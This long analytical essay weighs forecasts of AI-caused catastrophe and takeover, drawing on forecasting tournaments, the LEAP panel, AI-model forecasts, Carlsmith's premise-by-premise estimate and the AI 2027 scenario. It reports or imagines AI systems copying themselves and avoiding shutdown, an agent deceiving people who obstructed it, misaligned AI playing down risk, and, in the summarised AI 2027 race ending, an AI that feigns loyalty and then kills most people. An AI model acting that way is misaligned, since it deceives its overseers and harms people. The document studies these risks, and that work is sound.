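The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

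Most participants didn't change their estimates after months of argument. Two people who respect each other's judgment should each adjust at least a little on learning that the other's estimate is eight times higher or lower. That most didn't suggests they thought the other side was mistaken rather than aware of something they had missed.

### An attempt to explain the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why, a project it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from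 AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the project's arguments.

The sceptics and the worried experts could each summarize the other side's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31 hours.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by only about 1.2 points. The near-term economic effects of AI mattered even less to them.

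Sceptics said their views would shift if AI were shown to seek power in the real world, or if lethal technologies were developed. The worried experts cared more about progress in alignment research, though several more years without AI developing dangerous abilities would also have reassured them. The AI incidents of 2026 are more useful as evidence because the sceptics had said three years earlier what would shift their views.

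The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with the worried experts' 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, compared with the worried experts' 40%. But the sceptics' 0.12% depends heavily on the belief that the world changes slowly. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median worried expert 2045.

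The worried experts were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the project objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it doesn't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. This explains why the worried side relies on theory, but it doesn't make the theory more reliable.

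Christiano's forecast also relies on an argument with several steps. Some of the early steps were theoretical in 2023 but have now been partly observed. AI does a growing share of AI research, and at least one agent has deceived people who obstructed it. The sceptics therefore have less reason to distrust these steps than the later ones, in which AI systems seize power outside the companies that built them.

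### Forecasts from 2026

The institute's largest project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

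In May and June 2026, the median expert on LEAP gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to AI models in September. The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading models, which was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030.

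The participants in the 2022 tournament had answered almost the same question, so the table includes their medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
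| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts were no more worried about 2030 than the AI experts of 2022 were, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between. But the two groups had different members, and many of LEAP's experts come from outside AI research.

None of these figures is for a takeover, but we can roughly convert them. Suppose half of all takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and AI could cause such a catastrophe only through a takeover. A takeover is then twice as likely as the catastrophe, so LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 becomes 0.6%. Christiano's September figure of 15% over three years is 25 times as high.

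Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of this gap. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which converts to a 2% chance of takeover. The low figure may partly reflect the deadline, because AI that reached this level in 2029 would have little time left to cause a disaster. The converted figure rises to 10% by 2050. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

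The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying each group's two figures gives a chance of roughly one in six by that year. Most forecasters expected the event to come from a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, so it could happen without any AI system seeking power.

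### Asking AI about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from AI models every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's forecasting benchmark. AIRO also has a separate forecast for human disempowerment through AI, which is closer to Christiano's definition of takeover because it doesn't require mass death.

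The models' forecasts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% in total by the end of 2030. After the first year, the risk averages about 0.14% a year, or 14 times the first year's risk. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had forecast, its forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

It isn't clear how much independent thought goes into language models' forecasts. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had earlier been asked the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About a fifth of the models' explanations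 mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written.

The 10% answer to Kauk's question does not contradict AIRO's much lower figures for 2030, because the question had no deadline and included disempowerment. AIRO's forecast for catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3%. But if models mostly average human opinion, their agreement with human experts isn't a second source of evidence. A misaligned model might also have a reason to play down the risk.

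### One in five, but of what?

A study by MIT and the University of Queensland seems far more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or kill millions of people.

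However, the threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than LEAP's: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of privacy. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is over 800 million people. The damage could also be purely financial. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect AI to cause a catastrophe by this definition without expecting anything like a takeover.

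One of the 24 risks was AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that case, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe and five risks more than 10%. Conflicting goals was not among those five, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%. MIT Sloan puts the related risk of AI having dangerous capabilities at 12%. These percentages support the view that misalignment could do serious damage within five years, but we can't turn them into a probability of takeover without knowing which kinds of damage the experts had in mind.

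### How the forecasters scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than most participants expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

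| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so than the experts. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a combined factor of perhaps 5 is more reasonable.

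Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured far less than either group had predicted. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

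Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. This is some reason to take trends in AI seriously, at least over a few years, even when what they project looks implausible.

An event that LEAP's panel thought unlikely by 2027 has already happened. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's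 *The Wire* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced he had found a proof with the company's model Claude.

Events with a 10% probability do happen, so this doesn't show that the median forecast was unreasonable, but it does favour some experts over others. A quarter of them had given AI at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10% or less, so the first group considered the proof at least five times as likely as the second did. Many in the second group thought these problems required deep new concepts that language models could not produce. Others doubted that any success would count in time, because the rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize. Experts, superforecasters and the public had all given similar estimates, so the result gives little reason to trust one of these groups over the others.

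In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what time horizon AI would reach on METR's tests by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. When the survey began, the best model's time horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says that METR reported just over three hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Models have improved quickly since then, so both forecasts were very probably too low.

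Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' estimate of how much AI will have affected society by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts'. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is now 2047, and the experts' is 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 will see little chance of a takeover before 2030.

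People who worry about AI have also had their forecasts tested. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something like human extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were very close on two of five technical tests and fairly close on two others, but they underestimated AI's progress in computer security. They expected the leading companies to have $16 billion in annual revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would consider technology the country's most important problem.

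This counts against the idea that worried people believe all the hype. But it doesn't show that they are better forecasters than the superforecasters, because they forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three. Within the group, people who expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

### From benchmarks to takeover

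The tournament's results give only weak support for trusting the AI experts more about takeover, even though they were less wrong about AI progress. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the others.

The test was not very powerful, however. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, so people with very different ideas about AI could do equally well. Predicting the price of hydrogen accurately is also weak evidence of good judgment about superintelligence. The tournament therefore couldn't establish whose risk estimates were better, or whether they were equally good.

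The results on AI matter most for the first part of Christiano's argument. Someone who thought AI would take decades to do research-level mathematics had a reason to dismiss a takeover by 2029, and that reason no longer holds. But the tournament's scored questions did not cover whether a powerful AI system would turn against people or whether people could stop it, so a superforecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right about those.

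It is therefore better to correct the panels' forecasts than to discard them. Their unconditional figures depend partly on forecasts of AI progress, which have so far been too slow. Using their figures for rapid progress instead removes most of that error and keeps the experts' judgment about everything else. For a catastrophe by 2030, this raises LEAP's estimate from 0.3% to 1%, still far below Christiano's. The remaining gap must come from his other reasons for alarm, which concern how training shapes an AI system's goals and how badly companies protect their systems.

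The panels also answered before some of the most important evidence arrived. LEAP's survey on catastrophes closed in June and the AIRO forecasts date from 10 September, but the mathematical results that helped make Christiano more worried came in October and November. A new survey might give higher figures.

Waiting to see who is right would not help much either. We have seen that a year without a takeover barely separates a 10% forecast, like Christiano's, from a 0.1% one. Lowering the second forecast to 0.01% hardly changes the Bayes factor:

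99.99% / 90% = 1.11

One forecaster's estimate is a thousand times the other's. Even so, if both repeated their estimates every year, it would take about 22 years without a takeover for the evidence to favor the lower estimate by a factor of 10.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from problems like these that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record. They found no suitable past cases for AI and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids. They also argued that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

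They demonstrated this with two imaginary forecasters. The first knows the true probability of every event. The second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Luck on the other questions hides the difference. With logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, each would need to answer about a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, each would need to answer about a trillion.

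These enormous numbers apply only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both equally wherever they agree, so only the questions on which they differ matter. By our calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough with logarithmic scoring, or about 1,000 if all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%. The second forecaster would expect at least ten of those 1,000 events to happen, but on average only five would.

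So with enough questions about rare events, we can catch someone who exaggerates rare risks in general. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble an AI takeover, and a person could be well calibrated on floods and coups while exaggerating the danger from AI. The argument about past cases is therefore stronger than the mathematical one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the estimates were probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Published medians can influence later forecasts, so a narrower range of estimates may reflect imitation instead of new evidence. These are good reasons for caution, but bias can also make estimates too low, and the tournament's forecasters clearly underestimated AI's abilities.

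They found that logarithmic scoring also inflates forecasts. The penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher number. But the higher number is often correct. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should report 1%, for the same reason that we averaged the two bags of balls earlier.

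Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that governments need reasons they can explain to the people a policy would hurt. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt companies and researchers who benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject restrictions on AI development and support policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper on LEAP.

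A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI would probably increase it, as they also claimed. They had already argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. But building a dangerous technology also affects people who haven't agreed to it. NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

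Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves had called for policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and different readers will interpret that word very differently. Probabilities make such disagreements visible. They also show how opinions change with the news. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the invasion in February 2022, while some commentators were still saying there would be none.

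The invasion was easier to forecast than an AI takeover, because countries have often invaded their neighbours and the troops were visible from space. Hickman argues more convincingly that numbers help people find out why they disagree. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand.

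These numbers can't all be right. If the sceptic sees a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand, her current estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she claimed. Hickman apparently didn't notice the mistake, but it supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible" and said that a cyberattack would worry her.

Hickman also suggested paying less attention to people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. That is reasonable for forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament gives little reason to do the same for forecasts of extinction. She thought the exact distribution of risk estimates mattered less to policymakers than the warning signs and scenarios that forecasters identify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios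 instead of planning around a single figure.

This advice addresses much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A government can require AI companies to protect their models from theft without deciding between 0.3% and 15%, because that would be worth doing at either figure. Stopping AI development would mean giving up far more and is harder to justify at 0.3%. Governments could agree in advance to restrict the most powerful systems if independent tests found that they could copy themselves and resist shutdown. Both sides said in 2023 that similar evidence would change their minds.

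## Joseph Carlsmith's calculation and the AI 2027 scenario

A forecaster can estimate a single probability for the whole path to catastrophe, or divide the path into steps and estimate each one, as risk analysts did with Shuttle accidents. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took the second approach, multiplying six probabilities. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about how a takeover could happen, with dates based on a separate forecast of AI progress.

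### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek it and to stop people from interfering. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

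He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
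| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for every premise except the last gives 5.4%, which is roughly his estimate for a takeover in Christiano's sense. He called his overall figure of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

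AI progress could account for a change of about that size. If it were certain that people could build such systems and would want to, the other four probabilities would multiply to 9.9%. But AI progress can't raise the estimate much further, because it mainly affects the first two premises. Anyone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and ends up far above 10% must also have become more pessimistic about alignment or people's ability to stop a misaligned AI.

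Christiano's September estimate of 15% covers three years, while Carlsmith's covered 49. Christiano's short time frame depends on AI rapidly improving itself, a possibility Carlsmith stressed less than some other writers did.

### When multiplication misleads

Small changes to each probability can change the product a lot. If someone gives all six premises 90%, the product is 53%. Raising Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points each gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8%. Few people can tell whether they believe a claim about the 2060s at 40% or at 50%, so the same person could reasonably arrive at 1.8% or 12%.

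Yudkowsky thinks such calculations tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks unlikely if we divide the path to it into enough stages, because people hesitate to give any stage a probability of 95% or 99%. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination the following year.

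The stages were not independent. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage would then be 50%. But a candidate who survives the first few stages is almost certainly a strong one, so his chance of surviving all six would be about 27%.

Carlsmith avoided the simplest form of this mistake, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. He also added an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. The later steps are still hard to imagine. His 40% for disempowerment applies to a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Alignment has clearly gone badly in that world, which is a reason to go above 40%, but the damage has also given governments a warning, which is a reason to go below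 it. His premises describe only one route to disaster, so the total risk from AI should be higher than the product of their probabilities.

People can make the opposite mistake with a vivid story and overestimate its probability, because each event seems to follow from the last and they don't stop to ask how likely it is. Christiano's scenario has four main steps, from AI agents taking over their company to the overthrow of the US government. Someone who finds each step 70% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence only 24%. Carlsmith's method puts a number on each step, so a critic can point to the one that seems wrong.

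### Spreading the uncertainty over each step

The health economist Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a single number for each step hides how uncertain people are. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate steps based on Carlsmith's, assuming someone had already invented AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figure was 29.6%.

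Bates then replaced each average with a range of possible values. He repeatedly drew one value for each step and multiplied them. His best estimate fell to 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The estimate fell because one low value is enough to make the product low, while a high product needs high values at every step. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 100% or 20%. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 21.6%. But there are eight equally likely combinations:

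- one with a risk of 100%
- three with a risk of 20%
- three with a risk of 4%
- one with a risk of 0.8%

In half of them, the risk is 4% or less. The average over all eight is still 21.6%.

Someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is should use the average, for the same reason as with the two bags of balls. Bates's 1.6% is closer to the risk in a typical one of the worlds we might live in, so it is misleading to quote it as a correction of Carlsmith's 5%. Bates pointed out that a pessimist could read his result the other way, because if we don't live in a low-risk world, the risk is probably much higher than we expect. He wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in, for example by studying whether alignment is easy.

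The example also assumes that the uncertainties about the three steps are unrelated. If a single unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, made all three steps 100% likely or all three 20% likely, the average risk would be about 50%. The same effect made Trump's nomination more likely than winning six coin flips in a row.

On most steps, the self-described experts in Bates's survey gave answers close to those of the whole group. They differed mainly on the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. Carlsmith had put a similar step at 40%. Bates warned that the experts' higher figure may only reflect who chooses to become an expert.

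### How AI 2027 got its dates

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. Its AI can do all of the company's programming by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives before the end of the year.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first of these milestones, a superhuman coder, would arrive. They defined it as an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast, and that is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

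One of their methods was to extrapolate METR's time horizons. In March 2025, the best model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and they expected this length to double every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, which is ten doublings away. At a constant pace, that would take 45 months, until December 2028. But he and Lifland gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case it would take 29 months, until August 2027.

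Under this second assumption, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter. AI could then do tasks of any length by the end of 2028. Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of ten years. AI would reach that horizon in 2031 if the doubling time stayed constant, but in spring 2028 if it kept shrinking. The date therefore depends at least as much on a judgment about the trend's shape as on METR's measurements. These calculations leave out smaller adjustments, such as the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast.

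The other method started from the date when AI would master a set of AI research exercises. It then added time for everything else that real research requires, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. Many of these additions were little more than guesses. The forecasters later found that a coding error had made the result about nine months too early.

After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median forecast of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. The forecasters all assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow AI development.

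The scenario is set in 2027 because that was one of the most likely years in all the models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo also considered it the most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The most likely year can come before the median when there is a long tail of later dates. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, 2027 is the best single guess but still has an 80% chance of being wrong.

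In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland acknowledged that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought a detailed one was still valuable for its specific hypotheses. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, accepted that the story was conceivable but thought the future was vastly more likely to go some other way. The same is true of any detailed story, including Christiano's, and we can infer little from it about the chance of a takeover by some other path.

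### How the predictions have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a widely used programming test had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. The leading American companies were also within about two months of one another, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain led by three to nine months. Most of the scenario's descriptions held up well, such as its description of coding agents that work like employees but are unreliable.

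By August, the group estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the scenario's six months. However, the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, as the scenario predicted it would, and American companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's.

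The group graded its own predictions, and some of the grades required judgment. In April 2026, an independent project, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, on track or ahead of schedule. FutureSearch's forecasters had found the scenario farfetched in 2025, but a year later FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

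The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, partly because the group now expected a smaller speedup from partly automated research. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. But in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier by more than a year.

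| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Automated researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The automated researcher milestone is more demanding, because the company must prefer relying on AI alone to relying on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's forecast therefore moved by more than the difference between the dates.

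The biggest reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They now all think an automated researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

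When a measurement contradicts a model this strongly, either could be wrong. Suppose that before METR's report, the chance of a real speedup of this size was 4%, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report would then raise the probability to 25%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the group had other reasons to expect faster progress. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for an automated researcher, but several of them used figures from Anthropic or METR's report on it, so they are not independent confirmation.

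Other people who take the danger seriously changed their minds less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thought the revisions went in the right direction but should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to the November forecast by estimating perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes his post. Wilkins attributed nearly the same words to Christiano, apparently by mistake, which would explain why the 20% did not fit Christiano's other figures.

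Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved by about two years between early 2026 and August. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the group had said it would revise its dates in both directions. But a forecast of takeover within three years depends on the date of automation being right to within a year or two, and the methods behind AI 2027 have not produced dates that stable.

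### Two endings

The predictions checked so far are mostly about what AI can do, how much money it earns and how quickly it improves. They don't test whether AI would take over. The AI 2027 scenario has two endings, which share the same story until autumn 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI is misaligned, and the AI takes over. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. Everything the scenario predicted up to December 2026 belongs to both endings, so correct predictions from that period don't favor either one (a Bayes factor of 1).

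People who agree about capabilities can therefore still disagree about takeover, even if they all expect the AI systems Carlsmith described to arrive in 2027. If such systems are possible, his other probabilities imply an 8% chance that they disempower humanity, while the answers of Bates's self-described experts imply 32%.

In the race ending, the AI pretends to be loyal while governments let it build an automated economy. The American and Chinese systems then jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes the passage in which the AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

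### Kaveh's objection

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, finds the killing of humanity the least convincing part of the story. He has always assumed that machines could become more capable than people. But he objects that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on how AI would kill everyone. In his view, they treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked, or a chessboard on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win.

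Unlike a chess program, an AI trying to replace human industry would have to move enormous amounts of material around the world, which takes time however clever it is. It would also have to secretly prepare a simultaneous attack on every major city, which Kaveh considers impossible.

The scenario's short timeline is a serious problem. Superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the attack comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030. If the AI needed a thousand times as many robots as it started with, their number would have to double every three months. Doubling once a year would give it fewer than six times as many. The scenario's dates therefore depend heavily on how fast machines can build more machines, and we can learn little about that from tests of programming or mathematics.

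*My response to AI 2027* raises a different difficulty. The scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's, but people would have much better technology too, including better defences against disease. This is a good point if people still control those defences, but it is weaker in the race ending, where governments already depend on the same AI systems that plan the attack.

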